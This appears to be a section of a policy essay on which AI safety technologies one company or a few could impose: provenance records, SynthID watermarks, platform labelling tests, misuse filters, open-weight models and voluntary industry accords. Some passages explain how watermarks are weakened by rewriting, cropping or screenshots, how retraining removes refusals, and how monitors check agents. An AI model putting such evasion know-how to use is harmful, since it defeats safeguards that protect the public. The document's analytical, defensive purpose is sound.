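One actor could impose two of the ten technologies, a handful acting together could impose five, and nobody could impose the other three. The ten are illustrative rather than a random sample of all possible AI safety technologies, so two in ten is not an estimate of how often one actor could impose the next one. Some of the judgments are also close. For example, anyone who doubts that the United States, the EU and China will all require DNA screening would move it to the group that nobody could impose. But four more technologies would have to move into the first group before one actor could impose most of the ten.

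Watermarks and misuse filters have nearly the same scores in the table, but they are in different groups because incomplete adoption weakens filters more. Watermarks are useful if most AI pictures carry them, while a filter against biological weapons does little to stop a determined attacker who can use one capable model without a filter.

Cloud providers could make new customers prove their identity before renting computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have well over half of the world market, and few other companies can rent out the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model. If these few companies checked identities, they could find out who is training such models. They would miss someone who rents eight chips, because many small companies rent out that number. No provider has much reason to go first, since a customer it turns away can rent from a competitor.

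AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by operating a computer. The developer whose model runs an agent can have a second model check each step and stop the agent if it starts deleting files unrelated to its task. This helps that agent's user even if other agents aren't monitored, so a few developers with most of the market could provide most of the benefit.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed an AI that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Customers pay for agents, so a developer that built only this kind of AI would lose customers to competitors. A competitor's dangerous agent would also still threaten everyone. Bengio also suggests using such an AI to check what agents are about to do. This would be one more way of monitoring agents, and a handful of developers could adopt it.

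### Safer model files

Many developers used to publish AI models in pickle, a file format from the programming language Python that can contain instructions as well as numbers. Opening the file runs those instructions, so an attacker can hide malware in a model. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models, developed a format called safetensors that contains only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

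Hugging Face could reject every new pickle file at upload. Developers can convert a pickle file to safetensors in minutes, and those who left the site would lose most of their audience. So far the company has instead made safetensors the default in its own software and scanned pickle files for suspicious code.

Hugging Face would have much less power to impose a ban on models that lack safeguards. People who download models don't want malware, but some want a model that never refuses a request, and they would look for it elsewhere. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, people shared it through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Alibaba also runs a rival hub, ModelScope. Hugging Face can therefore impose a rule that its users hardly mind, but probably not one that they would go elsewhere to avoid.

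### How origin records and watermarks work

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a group of technology and media companies that publishes a standard for recording where a picture, video or sound file came from. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard attaches a record of how it made the file, computes a hash of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. If someone changes the content without making a new record, the hash no longer matches.

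*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) emphasises that a valid record shows where a file came from, not that the scene in it is real. For example, a photograph of a staged event can have a valid record.

Records are also easy to remove, since a screenshot copies the picture without them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers could deter removal only by treating a missing record as suspicious, which makes sense only if ordinary photographs carry records.

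Google's SynthID watermark is part of the content itself. For pictures, one neural network makes changes too small to see, and Google trains another to detect them even after cropping or compression. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a detection rate above 99% after common edits.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so Google changes how the model picks its words. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next word, using its normal probabilities. A secret key gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 at random, and the model writes the one with the higher score. If the candidates differ, at least one of them scores 1 with a probability of

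1 − ½ × ½ = ¾

In 200 words of marked text, about 150 would then score 1, compared with about 100, give or take 7, in ordinary text, so someone with the key can easily tell the two apart. But if the model gives one word all the probability, both candidates are that word, and choosing between them doesn't mark the text. This is why Google DeepMind (2024) warned that the watermark works less well on factual answers, such as naming the capital of France. Thorough rewriting or translation also weakens it.

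### Who marks their output

*AI Watermarking* (2026) identified only three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025: Amazon, Google and Meta. In May 2026 Google announced that OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao were adopting SynthID, its invisible watermark, and that over 100 billion images and videos carried it (Richardson and Kohli, *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, 2026). By October the total had passed 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The total grew by more than half a billion a day, but nobody knows what share of all AI pictures carry the watermark.

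*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how platforms label AI content under EU law, checked files from different tools to see which marks they contained before uploading them. These are five of the files.

| File | C2PA record | SynthID |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini video | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT image | Yes | Yes |
| Runway image | Yes | Yes |
| Grok image | Yes | No |
| Meta AI image | No | No |

The Meta image did have a simpler tag identifying it as AI-generated. Meta also has its own watermark, Content Seal. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, compared the detectors that companies had released by the summer and found that most recognised only their own maker's content, so someone with a suspicious picture might have to try several. On 7 October, Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Google's detector would be extended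 beyond Google's own models and first partners.

Camera makers are also divided. Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 use C2PA. In September Apple (2026) announced Apple Reference Image, which keeps an unalterable copy of what the iPhone's sensor recorded, for comparison with an edited version. Apple's feature doesn't use C2PA, judging by a test version of its software described in PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) adds that the feature would not launch in China, and that iPhones in the EU couldn't take such images at first.

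### What platforms do with the marks

A mark helps the public only if the platform showing the picture or video keeps the mark and displays a label. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. All eight removed the C2PA record, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube added a warning, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that viewers had to open the video's description to see it.

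Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only content from its own AI tool.

When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%.

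Much of this failure comes from poor coordination. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some of Meta's images by their simpler tag, which LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't check. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. Ordinary handling can also remove records. Indicator found that this could happen when someone saved an AI video on a laptop before uploading it.

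Watermarks survive more of this, but not all of it. In July 2026, Reuters tested Meta's detector on 40 images from Meta's newest image model. The detector recognised all the originals but only 45% of them after cropping, according to a press release from AI or Not (2026), which sells a competing detector. Meta said the tool was a preview. EBU Spotlight found that Google's detector missed an AI-generated picture after someone photographed it on a screen.

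Combining the methods works better. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, recommends a watermark that points to a copy of the origin record stored elsewhere, so a checker can recover the record if the platform deletes it. Microsoft examined 60 combinations of records, watermarks and stored fingerprints, and only 20 gave high confidence (The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*).

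Half a dozen platforms could solve the labelling problem for most of what people see. They could stop deleting records without anyone's permission, and few people would leave Instagram over a label. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it". TikTok has taken some steps. C2PA (2026) announced in July that the company had joined its steering committee and had labelled over three billion items as AI-generated, partly through users' own declarations.

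The platforms have less power over people who make unmarked AI pictures. Chrome can warn about every unencrypted site because it can always tell whether a connection is encrypted, but a platform can't reliably tell an unmarked AI picture from an old photograph, so it can't penalise whoever left out the mark. Someone who wants to deceive can choose an image generator that adds none. A handful of companies can at most label the AI pictures of people who aren't trying to hide anything, which is useful but falls well short of stopping deepfakes.

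The EU now requires AI companies to mark what their systems generate, and Google signed the accompanying code of practice in July (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Anthropic has begun to watermark text because of these rules. In October, OpenAI was preparing to do the same for ChatGPT in the EU, according to ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026). Companies can turn on text watermarks by region, so the rule may not spread beyond the EU.

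### Misuse filters and open-weight models

A misuse filter checks requests to an AI model, and often the model's answers, and blocks dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a virus more infectious. The developer runs the filter on its own servers, so thousands of companies that build products on the model get it whether they want it or not. In a test Anthropic published in early 2025, a filter reduced the success rate of attempts to trick its model from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing costs by about 24%.

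The developer of an open-weight model can't impose a filter this way, because other people run the model on their own computers and can leave the filter out. They can also retrain the model so it no longer refuses. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. If a leading developer blocks a dangerous use, an attacker may have to wait only about four months for an open-weight model that can do the same.

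How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Suppose the world is exposed to a new kind of attack until defenders have a defense against it, and they start working on one when the leading model can first help with the attack.

| Time defenders need | Exposure without a filter | Exposure with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
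| 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 20 months |

A filter can give a browser maker enough time to fix flaws in its browser, which was also the purpose of early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. But a filter gives far too little time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

The four-month estimate is for general ability, and the delay for a particular danger could be longer or shorter. For example, an open-weight developer might remove virology papers from the training data, which is harder to undo than a refusal. Many people who misuse AI also use whatever tool is easiest. The people who used Grok to make sexual images of women in January 2026 mostly wanted something they could do with a button in an app, and a filter would have stopped many of them. Leading developers can therefore prevent a good deal of casual misuse, but they can't keep a dangerous ability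 from a patient and competent attacker for long.

To impose a safety technology on everyone, someone would also have to control the release of open-weight models. Several of the strongest come from Chinese companies, so neither an American developer nor the US government could do it alone.

### Agreements among a few companies

Five of the ten technologies need a handful of actors to move together. In September 2026 AI companies tried two ways of doing this.

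On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this, the Indian news agency ANI reported. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

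The accord has wider reach, and its signatories include Nvidia, whose chips most of the others need. Nvidia could give the accord a penalty by selling its scarcest chips only to developers that had passed an audit. The accord doesn't require this, and a group of companies that agreed to cut off a competitor could be breaking competition law. Without a penalty, the accord resembles the recommendation against SHA-1 that certificate authorities ignored.

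The evaluator pledges cover only two companies, but they are easier to check. Outside evaluators know whether a company let them in and what it let them see, while few outsiders can judge a company's internal controls. Altman's promise to match Anthropic also helps with the bootstrapping problem, since neither company has to bear the burden alone. Either company could still withdraw at any time, and a developer that made no pledge loses nothing.

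Membership in C2PA doesn't guarantee that a company will add C2PA records to its AI content. Meta sits on the C2PA steering committee, but Indicator found in March that Meta didn't seem to add the records to pictures and videos made on its AI website. *Drowning in AI Slop* also found none in the Meta image it examined.

Agreements among a few companies work best when one member can penalise the rest. Certificate authorities, for example, accepted shorter certificate lifetimes after Apple showed that it would impose them anyway. No AI company has that kind of power over its competitors, so a penalty would most likely come from a law.

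### The case against relying on private power

Even a company that could impose a safety technology has good reasons to hesitate. The people affected can't vote the company out, as the blogger with the old archives complained about Google, and they may have no way to appeal. If a platform wrongly labels a newspaper photographer's picture "AI-generated", the photographer may lose a sale before anyone at the platform reads a complaint.

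Mistakes also spread further when many platforms rely on the same detector. Microsoft warns in its report that an attacker might copy a watermark from one file into another, though this is difficult. A genuine photograph of a crime could then test as AI-generated on every one of those platforms. Checks can confuse people even without an attack. The Intercept (2026) got inconsistent answers when it asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether a doctored picture posted by the White House contained a SynthID watermark.

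People can also abuse the system, including people who had no part in designing it. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs editing software that makes C2PA records. Later she anonymously sends reporters footage of a company's wrongdoing, and the record may identify her, although she never used AI. WITNESS supports transparency rules for AI, so its concern is careless design. As with Apple's photo scanning, a government could also press companies to use a filter for other purposes, such as blocking criticism.

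The reply is that delay also harms people. People could keep making sexual images with the Grok app while Apple and Google left it in their stores, and careless suppliers could keep selling DNA while the American screening policy was overdue. The same unelected companies also make a choice when they do nothing, since a platform that deletes origin records has already set a rule for all its users.

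A simple calculation shows when this reply is strong. Suppose a rule would prevent harm h each month, and waiting for a law or a public review would take t months. Let p be the probability that the rule is a mistake which the review would catch, and M the harm the mistake would do. Imposing the rule now is better if

(1 − p)·h·t > p·M

With h = 10, t = 12 and p = 0.2, the left side is 96. If the company can quickly reverse a mistake, M might be 300. The right side is then 60, so the company should act. If the harm is permanent, M might be 3,000 and the right side 600, so the company should wait.

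Hugging Face could easily reverse a ban on pickle files, and platforms could start keeping origin records immediately and fix faults as they appeared. But exposing a reporter's source is permanent, so the makers of editing software should settle how to protect names before anyone requires the records. The calculation also adds together harms to different people, and the filmmaker who loses her anonymity doesn't benefit when a label exposes a deepfake. A company that imposes a rule quickly therefore owes it to such people to publish its evidence, try the rule on a small group first and let someone outside the company hear appeals. Elected lawmakers should decide any rules about what people may ask or say, even if that takes longer.
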